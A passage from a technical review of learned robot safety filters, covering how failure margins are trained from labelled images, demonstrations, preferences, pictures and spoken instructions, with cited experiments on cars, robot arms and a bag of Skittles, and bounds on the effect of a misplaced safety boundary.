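A person then labels the images by marking the first frame in which a spill shows. Every later frame counts as failed, because spilled sweets stay spilled. The lead author labelled all 1,300 recordings in about two and a half hours, or seven seconds each. A bag that is bound to spill but hasn't spilled yet is labelled safe, because the safety value is meant to identify such states.

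The labels are used to fit a margin ℓ(z). The learner then practises inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill any more sweets during this stage. Each practice run starts from a recorded image. The learner picks actions, the model predicts the latent states that follow, and ℓ(z) scores them. The update is the discounted one that Fisac and colleagues proposed, with z in place of s. The runs have to be short (25 steps in the simplest experiment) because the predictions gradually drift away from anything in the recordings.

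Discounting does little harm here. With γ = 0.9999 and a margin between −1 and 1, the false-safe error calculated earlier affects only states at least about 6,900 steps before the failure, which is nearly eight minutes at the robot's 15 steps per second.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could replace the human labeller. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes asking such a model whether an image shows a failure, then setting the margin to a negative constant for yes and a positive one for no. This saves labour, but the margin still has only two values.

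### The hinge loss, term by term

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy fit the margin by minimising a *hinge loss*:

loss = average over safe images of max{ 0, δ − ℓ(z) } + average over failed images of max{ 0, δ + ℓ(z) }

The first term penalises safe images whose margin is below δ, a positive constant, and the second penalises failed images whose margin is above −δ. With δ = 0.75, a safe image with a margin of 0.9 adds nothing, one with a margin of 0.3 adds 0.45, and one with a margin of −0.5 adds 1.25. The loss averages each group separately, so a few hundred failed images carry as much total weight as many thousands of safe ones.

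The constant δ rules out the useless solution of giving every image a margin of zero. That solution would have no loss if δ were zero, but with δ = 0.75 it has a loss of 1.5.

Once an image is on the correct side of δ or −δ, the loss doesn't restrict its margin, so two equally safe images could get margins of 3 and 20. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore apply tanh to the output, which brings both within 0.01 of 1. This keeps the margin bounded, as the discounted update requires, but also flattens it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses tanh(0.1ℓ) instead, which would turn the same two margins into 0.29 and 0.96.

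No loss function can recover information that the latent state lacks. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a filter must treat states identically if they have the same latent state, so it can reject the unsafe ones only by rejecting the safe ones too.

### Cars, blocks and sweets

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy first tested the method on a simulated car that has to steer around a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. When learned from images, the value misclassified 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% when learned from the car's true position and heading. Most of the image-based errors were cautious, with 2.1% of states wrongly classified as unsafe and 0.3% wrongly classified as safe. The image-based policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states where an exact controller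 could do so, and the policy using the true state kept it safe from 246. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so it would have been wrong to count all contact as failure. In one recording, the red blocks started to tip at step 14 and were down at step 28. The margin became negative only at step 28, but the safety value was already negative at step 14.

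The arm's own policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. The comparison also included SQRL, a cost-based filter that used the same world model and failure classifier but intervened when the estimated risk of a violation exceeded a set limit. Each row covers 50 trials.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
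| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter did best, but it beat the better SQRL setting by only six trials. SQRL was very sensitive to its limit. The latent safety filter also has a threshold, but the table covers only one setting of it.

The third test used the real bag. To get a policy that reliably spilled, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside. With an open bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. A second policy, trained to grasp the bag properly, spilled a single sweet across its trials both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

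The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that DINOv2 recognised the new bags as similar but that the prediction network had never learned how a stiffer bag moves, in which case better labels would not have helped.

### Why yes-or-no labels can't rank actions

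These are all switching filters, which step in only at the last moment. The gentler kind, which picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, needs a rule for what is permitted. One such rule uses a *control barrier function*, a function whose value may shrink only gradually as the system nears danger. If the safety value plays this role, the filter permits an action u when

Q(z, u) ≥ α V(z)

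where α is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With α = 0.5, one step may use up at most half of the remaining safety value. The condition is useful only if the value distinguishes actions that are all still safe.

The car and the wall show what goes wrong. Suppose the car is 20 m away at 10 m/s, can brake at up to 5 m/s², and chooses its braking for the next second:

| Braking | Value with signed distance | Value with plus or minus one |
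|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 m/s² | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 m/s² | 10 | 1 |

With the signed distance, V is 10 at the start, so for α = 0.5 the next value must be at least 5, and the filter makes the car brake at about 2.2 m/s². With the plus-or-minus-one margin, all three actions pass, so the driver can hold speed. One second later, the car is 10 m from the wall and only full braking will prevent a crash, so the gentler filter now behaves like a switching one.

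A hinge-trained margin has nearly the same shape. The last image before a spill and the first one after it can look almost identical, but with δ = 0.75 their margins have to differ by at least 1.5. Further from the boundary, the loss doesn't require any slope, and tanh flattens much of any slope there is. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) also object that classifier margins don't show how close a state is to failure, and they use similarity to an example image instead.

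*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) describes the same problem in a planner for a robot arm. The planner follows the gradient of a collision classifier and gets stuck because that gradient is almost zero far from an obstacle and very large next to it. Ravula and Ramesh replaced the classifier with an unbounded function, trained with a hinge loss, that also had to shrink gradually along the planner's own steps. With one fixed obstacle, success rose from 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings to 75.6%. With random obstacles, the new function reached only 33.0%, compared with 70.5% for their reproduction of the original classifier planner. They attribute the poor result partly to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles. They changed the loss, the bounds and the planning method together, so the experiment doesn't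 isolate the effect of the slope.

### How the margin's slope limits the value's

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, relate the smoothness of the safety value to that of the margin. They use the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in a function's output per unit change in its input. Let L_ℓ be this constant for the margin and L_V for the discounted safety value. For the dynamics, L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states when both take the same action. If γL is less than 1, then

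L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) }

The proof compares two states a distance x apart. If the minimum in the equation for V is the present margin, the two values differ by at most L_ℓ x. If it is the future term, the present margin still contributes up to (1 − γ)L_ℓ x, and the next states, which are at most Lx apart, contribute up to γL_V Lx. This gives L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL L_V. Solving for L_V gives the second term in the bound, but requires dividing by 1 − γL, which must be positive.

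If the dynamics never push states apart (L ≤ 1), the value is no steeper than the margin. The bound loosens quickly as L rises above 1. At the γ of 0.995 that Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues used, the value can be up to 1.7 times as steep as the margin for L = 1.002, 4.9 times for L = 1.004 and 200 times for L = 1.005. Just above that, the bound no longer applies because its condition fails.

Even the example of the car and the wall doesn't meet the condition. A faster car gets further ahead of a slower one at every step, which makes L about 1.01 at 50 steps a second, with the state in metres and metres per second. The exact value is indeed steeper than the margin in this example, since at 10 m/s each extra metre per second lowers V by about 2 m, while ℓ = d doesn't depend on speed. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a world model's latent space,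 and that contact between objects can make L large. They treat the theorem as a reason to try smoother margins.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value when the condition holds, but not that a smooth margin is necessary. Without discounting, a margin of exactly 1 or −1 produces a value that can only be 1 or −1, so the value has to jump at the edge of the unsafe set. A low Lipschitz constant isn't enough for ranking actions, because dividing any margin by ten lowers its Lipschitz constant tenfold but leaves every comparison between actions unchanged. The margin also has to keep changing between safe states and failed ones.

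### Adding a slope without new labels

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues get such a margin from the same yes-or-no labels. They borrow the method from Wasserstein GANs, image generators whose training relies on a smooth function that separates real images from generated ones. Their loss has three parts:

loss = λ_W × (average ℓ over failed images − average ℓ over safe images)
+ λ_gp × average of (slope of ℓ at ẑ − β)²
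+ λ_sign × hinge loss with δ = 0

The first part pushes the margins of safe images up and those of failed images down. Unlike the hinge loss, it keeps pushing however far apart the margins are, so on its own it would make the margin steeper and steeper.

The second part, the *gradient penalty*, prevents this. At each training step, the method takes one safe and one failed latent state and picks a random point ẑ on the straight line between them. It measures the slope of ℓ there and penalises any difference from a target β. The penalty is the same for a slope that is too shallow as for one that is too steep by the same amount, so it discourages flat stretches as well as jumps. If the two latent states are 10 units apart and β is 0.1, a margin with the target slope all along that line falls by 1 from the safe state to the failed one.

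The third part, a hinge loss, fixes the position of zero by penalising every margin with the wrong sign. Adding 5 to every margin would not change the first two parts, but it would give many failures positive margins. The hinge loss can use δ = 0 because the first part already rules out a margin that is zero everywhere.

The result resembles a signed distance in the latent space. No one has labelled how close a bag is to spilling, so the values between the labels come from how the world model arranges images. Two latent states can be close because the images look alike, even if one bag is far more likely to spill.

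The method also adds settings to tune. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues fixed λ_gp at 10 and chose β from the average slope at the start of training. They then adjusted λ_W until the margins didn't greatly exceed 1, and λ_sign until classification was accurate. Setting λ_W too high can cancel the smoothing.

They also changed the data used to learn the value, taking half of the practice runs from the task policy. A learner that practises only the safest actions rarely encounters the results of actions such as dragging a bag across the table, which the gentler filter has to evaluate.

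### Smaller corrections in simulation

The first comparison used a simulated car with two round obstacles and a task policy that avoided them in only 41% of runs. The gradient penalty reduced the largest change in the margin between consecutive steps of a run from an average of 1.2 to 0.17, or by 86%. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose only slightly, from 0.981 to 0.991. This improvement came from false-unsafe errors, which fell from 2.5% of states to 0.6%, while false-safe errors rose from 0.63% to 1.0%.

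Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues then measured how far each filter moved the steering command, which could range from −2 to 2, whenever it stepped in:

| Filter | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Closest permitted action | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Reduction | 13% | 45% |

The 45% and 13% figures compare each gentler filter with the switching filter that used the same margin. Much of the difference between them is because the penalty made the switching filter's corrections larger. The penalty reduced the gentler filter's average correction from 1.3 to 1.1, or about 15%, but individual corrections varied by around 1. These averages don't account for how often each filter made corrections. Both gentler filters were as safe as their switching counterparts, at 97% without the penalty and 100% with it.

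The setting α had an effect only when the margin was smooth. Lowering α from 0.95 to 0.7 raised the average correction from 1.1 to 1.3 with the penalty, but left it at 1.3 without the penalty. This is expected from the car example, because if all safe actions have almost the same value, it hardly matters how much of that value the filter lets the car use up.

### Fewer stalls with the real bag

The differences were much larger with the real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The task policy had learned from both good and bad grasps, and the bag started in one of three positions that led to different behaviour. Each filter had 20 trials from each position. The table shows how often the arm lifted the bag without spilling.

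| Filter | Policy always spills | Policy never spills | Policy's grasp varies | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| Switching, with the penalty | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| Closest permitted action, without the penalty | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| Closest permitted action, with the penalty | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

None of the filters allowed a spill. The first two turned spills into stalls, in which the arm never lifted the bag, so the overall success rate stayed at 38%. The gentler filter with the penalty steered the arm to a grasp that worked. The last two rows use the same labels and kind of filter, and differ only in how the margin was trained.

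Most of the improvement came from the first position, where success rose from none of 20 trials to all 20. In the third position, it rose from 3 to 8, and the other 12 trials (60%) stalled. A smoother margin can't fix these stalls. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes moved the arm into situations unlike any in the policy's demonstrations, and the policy then couldn't continue.

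The gradient penalty was not enough by itself. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, a filter trained with the penalty but without practice runs from the task policy moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

The results suggest that classification accuracy is a poor predictor of how a filter will behave. The evidence is indirect, because the nearly equal F1 scores come from the simulated car and the large difference in success comes from the arm. The study also doesn't test whether the smooth margin correctly measures closeness to a spill. It shows only that the slope was useful for one bag, with one policy and one world model.

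### Grading and ranking in other experiments

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared graded and two-valued margins more directly, while training robot policies that follow written instructions. For the graded margin, a vision-language model scored each image on questions such as how near the closest obstacle was. The two-valued margin was +1 for safe and −5 for a collision. Success means finishing the task without any violation, and cost is the average total per episode.

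| Task | Success, two-valued | Success, graded | Cost, two-valued | Cost, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through clutter | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Fetching an object | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The graded margin was better on both measures only for household navigation. In two tasks it succeeded more often but had higher costs, and in the fetching task it succeeded less often but had lower costs. Tayal and Nambi argue that the two-valued margin makes the learner too cautious because it is uninformative away from the boundary. Setting the value for failure to −5 may also contribute, because by the earlier formula for averages over chance, a state then counts as unsafe once its probability of failure exceeds one in six, compared with one in two for a margin of plus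 or minus one. Unlike the gradient-penalty margin, the graded margin also used more information.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) separated the ability to recognise danger from the ability to rank actions. In simulation, a robot policy proposed 16 movements at each decision, and learned critics predicted which would break a safety rule within half a second. Each critic's score was the chance that it gave an unsafe case a higher risk estimate than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across all decisions, the critics given the proposed movement scored between 0.778 and 0.864. A critic given only the state also scored 0.864, although it must give all 16 movements the same risk. Among movements proposed at the same moment, the critics given the movement scored only 0.551 to 0.560.

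The critics had few chances to learn to tell safe movements from unsafe ones, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both. They were also ordinary risk predictors, not safety values, so the experiment doesn't test the gradient penalty. But a critic's high overall score doesn't show that it can choose between actions.

How much ranking matters depends on the alternatives available to the filter. Using an exact simulator for predictions, Bolla tried a simpler filter that ignored the policy's other 15 proposals. When the first proposal looked unsafe, its only alternatives were two fixed fallback motions, lifting the arm straight up or lifting it away from the nearest object. Its safety rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one set of tasks and within 3.5 points on a second, though it completed slightly fewer tasks in the second set.

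## Inferring the boundary from demonstrations, preferences and example images

Someone has to cause a failure before anyone can label it. That is acceptable for a few hundred spilled sweets, but not for 150 car crashes. Recordings of people driving safely are much easier to get, and *inverse constraint learning* uses them to infer what the drivers were avoiding. Other methods learn from people's comparisons of recordings, or let people describe a failure with a picture or a sentence after training.

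### A game between a policy and a constraint

A safe demonstration contains no failures, so the method infers the boundary from the faster or otherwise better options that the demonstrator (the *expert*) passed up. If a driver goes around a clearing when driving straight across would be faster, there is probably something in the clearing to avoid. The method therefore requires a reward that represents the expert's goal, as well as a record of what the expert did.

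Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, treat the problem as a game, using a formulation that Kim and colleagues published in 2023. One player chooses policies and the other chooses a cost c(s) for every state. They take turns:

- for each task, the policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose total cost stays within a small limit;
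- the constraint player finds the cost function that charges those policies the most compared with the expert, averaged over tasks.

In the first round nothing is forbidden, so the learner drives through the clearing. The constraint player then assigns the clearing a high cost, because the learner went there and the expert didn't. If the learner finds another shortcut that the expert didn't take, the constraint player assigns that a high cost in the next round. In practice, the constraint player is a classifier trained to tell the learner's states from the expert's, and the policy player is a constrained reinforcement-learning algorithm.

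### Why the game finds the unsafe set

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this game recovers the unsafe set rather than the failure set.

Their lemma compares two experts with the same reward, one required to stay out of the failure set and the other out of the whole unsafe set. Both have the same best policies. A policy that never fails can't enter the unsafe set, because every path from there leads to failure. A policy that stays out of the unsafe set also never fails, because the failure set lies inside it. Safe behaviour therefore can't show whether the expert had in mind the failure set, the unsafe set or something in between. For example, a driver who can brake at 5 m/s² and never hits the wall is always at least 10 m away when approaching it at 10 m/s, whether the driver is thinking of the wall or of the stopping distance.

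The theorem shows which set the game picks. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the expert takes every permitted path with some probability and the unconstrained learner takes every path there is. The best classifier in the first round is then

c(s) = log( learner's visit frequency at s / expert's visit frequency at s )

If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 1%, the cost is 0.69. If the expert's share is only 0.001%, the cost rises to 7.6, and if the expert never visits the state, the cost is infinite. Since the expert visits every safe state and no unsafe ones, the states with infinite cost are exactly the unsafe set, and one round is enough to find them.

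It is a strong assumption that experts cover every safe state. A state may be missing from real recordings because it is dangerous, or because it is pointless or uncomfortable, and the method can't distinguish these cases. For example, few people drive at 10 m/s when they are 11 m from a wall, although the car could still stop. A constraint learned from ordinary drivers would therefore forbid that speed at distances well over 10 m, which is a false-unsafe error. Using many tasks helps, because the demonstrations then only need to cover the safe states collectively. False-safe errors can also occur. If a cliff isn't on the way to any goal, the learner is unlikely to go there, so the constraint player may not learn to forbid it.

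The lemma also requires that failure be certain from every unsafe state. If the unsafe set is defined for the worst possible gust of wind, an expert can cross part of it unharmed on a calm day, and those states will then look safe in the recordings.

### Two cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars driving between different start and goal points around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both cars roll forwards at a speed of 0.6 by default, and a disturbance pushes them by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 and the sluggish one by up to 0.7, with the same limits on how fast they turn. The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it, while the sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1.

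The experts were policies trained with full knowledge of the obstacle. After five rounds of the game on about 200 tasks, the inferred constraints looked similar to the unsafe sets that a conventional solver computed on a grid. The unsafe set is little more than the obstacle itself for the agile car, but clearly larger for the sluggish one. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which made it look as if the method recovered the failure set.

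They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the experts' coverage. More tasks would have filled the gaps, but each one requires training a full policy inside the game. The test also used only one kind of car, with experts built to fit the theory, so it provides little evidence about human demonstrations.

In practice, classifiers output finite costs, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a state is forbidden. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses an inferred constraint to label simulated states, then trains a control barrier function on the labels. The loss pulls the cost towards 1 on the learner's states and towards −1 on the expert's. If the learner visits a state n_L times and the expert n_E times, a flexible network learns the cost (n_L − n_E)/(n_L + n_E). A threshold of 0.6 then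 forbids every state that the learner visited at least four times as often as the expert. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for two of their four simulated systems, 0.4 for another and 0.3 for the last, which correspond to ratios of 4, 2.3 and 1.9. Their filters performed about as well as filters trained on the true labels, but a designer without true labels would have little basis for choosing the threshold. The cost also compares visit counts, so it doesn't measure distance from failure as a margin should.

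### The price of safe demonstrations

Safe recordings may be easy to collect, but the learner still has to try the rewarding things that the expert avoided, which outside a simulator means actually breaking the rules. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid this by learning a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations and using it to generate nearby paths with a higher reward. They treat these paths as likely violations because the expert would otherwise have taken them. They also use the fact that a small change can improve an optimal path only if it breaks a constraint. In simulated robot tasks, their method led to safer policies than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings, including one that needs some recordings that may be unsafe.

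This relies on the expert being close to optimal for a reward the learner knows. For example, a driver who takes a long route because he is lost will appear to the learner to be avoiding something.

### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

Since the unsafe set depends on the brakes, a constraint learned from one vehicle may not suit another. The learned set has to become the second vehicle's failure set, with a new unsafe set around it. The table gives the distances from the wall at 10 m/s for a car that brakes at 5 m/s², a lorry that brakes at 2.5 m/s² and an imaginary vehicle that stops instantly.

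| Demonstrations from | Moved to | Learned boundary | After recomputing | Correct boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instant stopper | lorry | 0 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| car | lorry | 10 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| lorry | car | 20 m | 20 m | 10 m |

In the last row the car has to keep twice the distance it needs. Recomputing can't correct this, because the lorry's recordings contain nothing closer. The extra caution can even make a task impossible, for instance when the forbidden regions around two trees close a gap that a nimbler vehicle could drive through.

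Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint moved from a moderately agile system, such as a car, to a less agile one, such as a lorry, is also too cautious. This doesn't follow from their own assumptions, under which the lorry's unsafe set contains the car's. Forbidding the car's unsafe set therefore rules out no state that is safe for the lorry. A transferred constraint would rule out safe states if neither set contained the other, as when one vehicle brakes better and the other steers better.

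The second row is safe only because of the recomputing. If a designer mistakenly used the learned boundary directly in a filter, the lorry would start braking at 10 m and hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. They haven't tested this. With the car and the lorry, it would give the car's unsafe set, which is still larger than the failure set. They also suggest learning from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the classifier is given the distance d but not the speed, drivers who creep up to the wall to park will cover every distance above zero, and the learned set will be d < 0.

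Abstract rules offer a similar advantage. *ILCL* (2025) learns temporal-logic rules from demonstrations, also through a two-player game. A robot arm used the learned rules to insert a peg into holes tilted at angles absent from the demonstrations. But the arm stayed the same and needed four hours of new training for each angle.

### What comparisons can identify

Demonstrating a task takes skill, whereas most people can say which of two recordings looks safer. The recordings now have to include bad behaviour, so a simulator is again the obvious place to get them. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use such comparisons when neither the cost nor the budget is known. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, in which the probability that someone prefers recording A to recording B is

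1 / (1 + exp(C(A) − C(B)))

where C is a recording's total cost. Only the difference between the costs matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore can't locate the budget, however many there are. They can reveal how large the differences are if people are inconsistent, because close calls produce more disagreement. If people always pick the recording with the lower cost, comparisons reveal only the order, and Li and colleagues do assume feedback without noise or inconsistency.

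To fix the zero point, they also ask whether each recording is acceptable. They treat the answer as a comparison with an imaginary recording that is exactly at the limit and has a cost of zero, so the learned budget is also zero.

A learned cost can put recordings in the right order and label each one correctly but still get their average wrong, and the budget applies to the average. Suppose the budget is 20 and three recordings of a policy have true costs of 5, 15 and 100. Subtracting the budget gives −15, −5 and 80, which average 20, so the policy is far over budget. Learned costs of −1.5, −1 and 2 have the same order and signs but average −0.17, so the policy passes. Li and colleagues argue that this mistake is common because one accident tends to lead to others, which gives real costs a long tail that the Bradley-Terry model tends to miss.

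They fix this with a *dead zone*, which pushes the cost of every unacceptable recording above a positive number δ instead of just above zero. If this raises the last cost in the example from 2 to 3, the average becomes 0.17 and the policy fails, as it should. The table shows the true average costs of policies trained with different cost functions on three simulated navigation tasks.

| Task and limit | True cost | Bradley-Terry | With dead zone | Learned yes-or-no cost |
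|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

The plain model exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%. The yes-or-no cost was so strict that the robot earned little reward. With the dead zone, costs stayed just under the limits and reward was close to that of the policy trained on true costs, except on Push, where reward was about a third lower.

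However, Li and colleagues found that a dead zone of δ = 0.1 was too small and one of δ = 2 too cautious, and they judged this against true costs, which a designer in the field won't have. They adjust δ during training so that the predicted share of unacceptable recordings matches the share that people report, but this doesn't measure how bad the failures are. It also requires people to keep labelling while the policy trains. Without those extra labels, the average cost on Goal rose from 18.5 to 22.7, which is over the limit.

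When people judge a whole recording, they also don't identify which moment was to blame. Every recording in which the car passes the point of no return ends in a crash if it runs long enough, so the learned cost could fall on either the crash or the moment when it became unavoidable. This is the same ambiguity as in the lemma. Showing people clips that stop before the crash would help separate the two.

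### Giving the failure as a picture

All of these methods fix the failure set during training. Agrawal and colleagues' AnySafe, mentioned earlier, lets a user supply a picture of the unwanted outcome afterwards. With the signs used here, its margin is

ℓ(z) = τ − similarity(z, z_c)

where z is the current latent state, z_c is the latent state for the picture, and τ is a threshold. The margin is negative when the scene looks too much like the picture. To prepare for any picture, Agrawal and colleagues train the safety value with randomly chosen images from the world model's recordings in the role of z_c.

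The world model's raw similarity measure was a poor guide to danger. On a simulated car, a filter using it averaged 76% accuracy over safe and unsafe states. Training a small extra network to judge similarity by the car's position raised this to 94%, compared with 97% for a filter built for one fixed obstacle. But the extra network also limits what users can specify with a picture. If it has learned to compare positions, they can't use a picture to mark anything else as unsafe.

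The threshold τ comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from examples. People mark pairs of images that should count as the same failure, and the method sets τ low enough to catch a given share of them. To catch 90% with 999 such pairs, τ is set to the similarity of the 900th pair, counting from the most similar. This guarantees that τ catches 90% of new pairs of the same kind on average. The guarantee covers only the margin, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the learned safety value adds little error.

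AnySafe also ran on a real arm sweeping chocolates across a table. When the user's picture showed the chocolates midway between two regions with dedicated filters, AnySafe detected the new danger, which the dedicated filters missed. The method needed 1,300 recordings, 300 of them with labelled object positions, and another 4,000 labelled images to set the threshold. It works only for pictures like those in the world model's training data.

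### Giving the failure in words

A spoken instruction takes even less effort to give. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person tells a wheeled robot something like "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model draws a box around the area in the camera image, and the robot projects the box onto the floor and adds it to the failure set. A solver then updates the unsafe set, starting from the previous solution to save time. The method avoids the transfer problem of demonstrations because the person describes only the failure and the solver accounts for the robot's dynamics.

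The errors now come from wording and timing. For a workout area in a simulated home, "floormat and weights" produced a failure set 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. Each update took about three seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 3 m. A warning given 9 seconds into the run came in time, but one given at 12 seconds came too late. Since the method only adds to the failure set, it never removes a false detection.

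*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* avoids the delay by training one filter that takes the instruction as input. To check that the filter responds to the words, the researchers put two objects in front of a simulated arm, named one of them as an obstacle, and steered the arm towards each in turn.

| Task and objects | Hit the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|
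| Grabbing, familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Grabbing, new | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new | 56% | 70% |

The filter clearly distinguished between the two with familiar objects, but most of the difference disappeared with new objects in the grabbing task. In the main wiping test, the filter reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt wiped also fell, from 62% to 6%.

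The margin used in training was still a distance computed by the simulator, not one derived from the instruction. Of eleven vision-language models tested as judges of failure, the best recognised only 56% of failures, although it was right about 95% of the safe images. Several others labelled almost every image safe. A margin trained on such labels would contain many false-safe errors.

### One filter for several robots

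The remaining option is to use the same failure margin for every robot and let the safety value depend on the robot's body. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) do this in *CrossSafe* for five simulated two-armed robots. The margin is the signed distance between the obstacle and the robot, including anything it is holding. The filter receives the position and speed of each arm segment, so it can assign different safety values to the same scene for different robots. In each test, they trained the filter on four robots and also tested it on the fifth.

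Without a filter, the robots hit the obstacle in 64.1% of episodes. The filter reduced this to 39.8% on robots it was trained on and 49.8% on the robot left out of training. Filters trained on a single robot averaged 54.4% on the others, so training on several robots seems to help, but the results varied by about 8 points between training runs. Compared with using no filter, four of the five robots had fewer collisions with a filter that wasn't trained on them, while the fifth, Piper, went from 51.6% to 56.0%.

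## What a misplaced boundary does to the learned safe set

A failure set inferred from drivers, pictures or instructions will be wrong somewhere, and so will most sets that engineers write by hand. Any of four faults could make the car crash. The designer may have placed the wall 1 m too far away, left cyclists out of the failure set, or included a failure that the sensors can't detect, such as overheated brakes. Or the car may predict its own motion wrongly in conditions missing from its training data, such as ice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in *Towards Safe World Models*. They attribute each failure to the earliest stage at which something went wrong, and warn that a collision alone doesn't reveal that stage. Finding it matters because the remedy for one fault may not help with another.

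### An error of ε in the margin

A slightly misplaced boundary is the easiest fault to handle. Suppose the designer uses a margin ℓ̂ that differs from the correct margin ℓ by at most ε in every state. Then the corresponding safety values, V̂ and V, also differ by at most ε in every state.

To prove this, take a single path. At the moment when ℓ is lowest, ℓ̂ is at most ε higher than ℓ. The path's score under ℓ̂ can't exceed the value of ℓ̂ at that moment, so it is at most ε above the score under ℓ. Swapping ℓ and ℓ̂ in this argument shows that it is also at most ε below.

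The policy that is best under ℓ̂ scores V̂(s) under ℓ̂, so it scores at least V̂(s) − ε under ℓ, and the best policy under ℓ does at least as well. This gives V(s) ≥ V̂(s) − ε, and swapping the margins again gives V̂(s) ≥ V(s) − ε. The result also holds with a worst-case opponent and for the discounted equation, because minima, maxima and weighted averages can't widen a gap of ε.

Therefore, if V̂(s) is at least ε, then V(s) is at least zero and the state is safe. A filter can ensure safety by requiring the next state's learned value to be at least ε instead of zero. If the learned value starts at ε or more, the filter can always keep it there, just as an ordinary filter can keep its value at zero or more. The buffer makes the filter more restrictive, since it may now reject states whose correct value is almost 2ε. ε has to cover only errors that make the margin too high, because only those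 can cause a crash.

Raising the threshold is equivalent to enlarging the failure set, because subtracting a constant from every margin subtracts the same constant from every safety value. AnySafe (Agrawal et al.) uses this property to let a user change how close the robot may come to the pictured failure by changing one number, without retraining the filter.

*DeepReach* and similar methods add further errors when they learn the value. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) applies the same remedy to those errors, looking for the smallest uniform correction to the learned value that makes its safe set sound. The worst state determines the size of the correction.

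### When a small error moves the set a long way

The bound limits how much the value changes, but not how far the boundary moves. As with a network's errors, that distance depends on the slope of V, and it can be very large where V is nearly flat.

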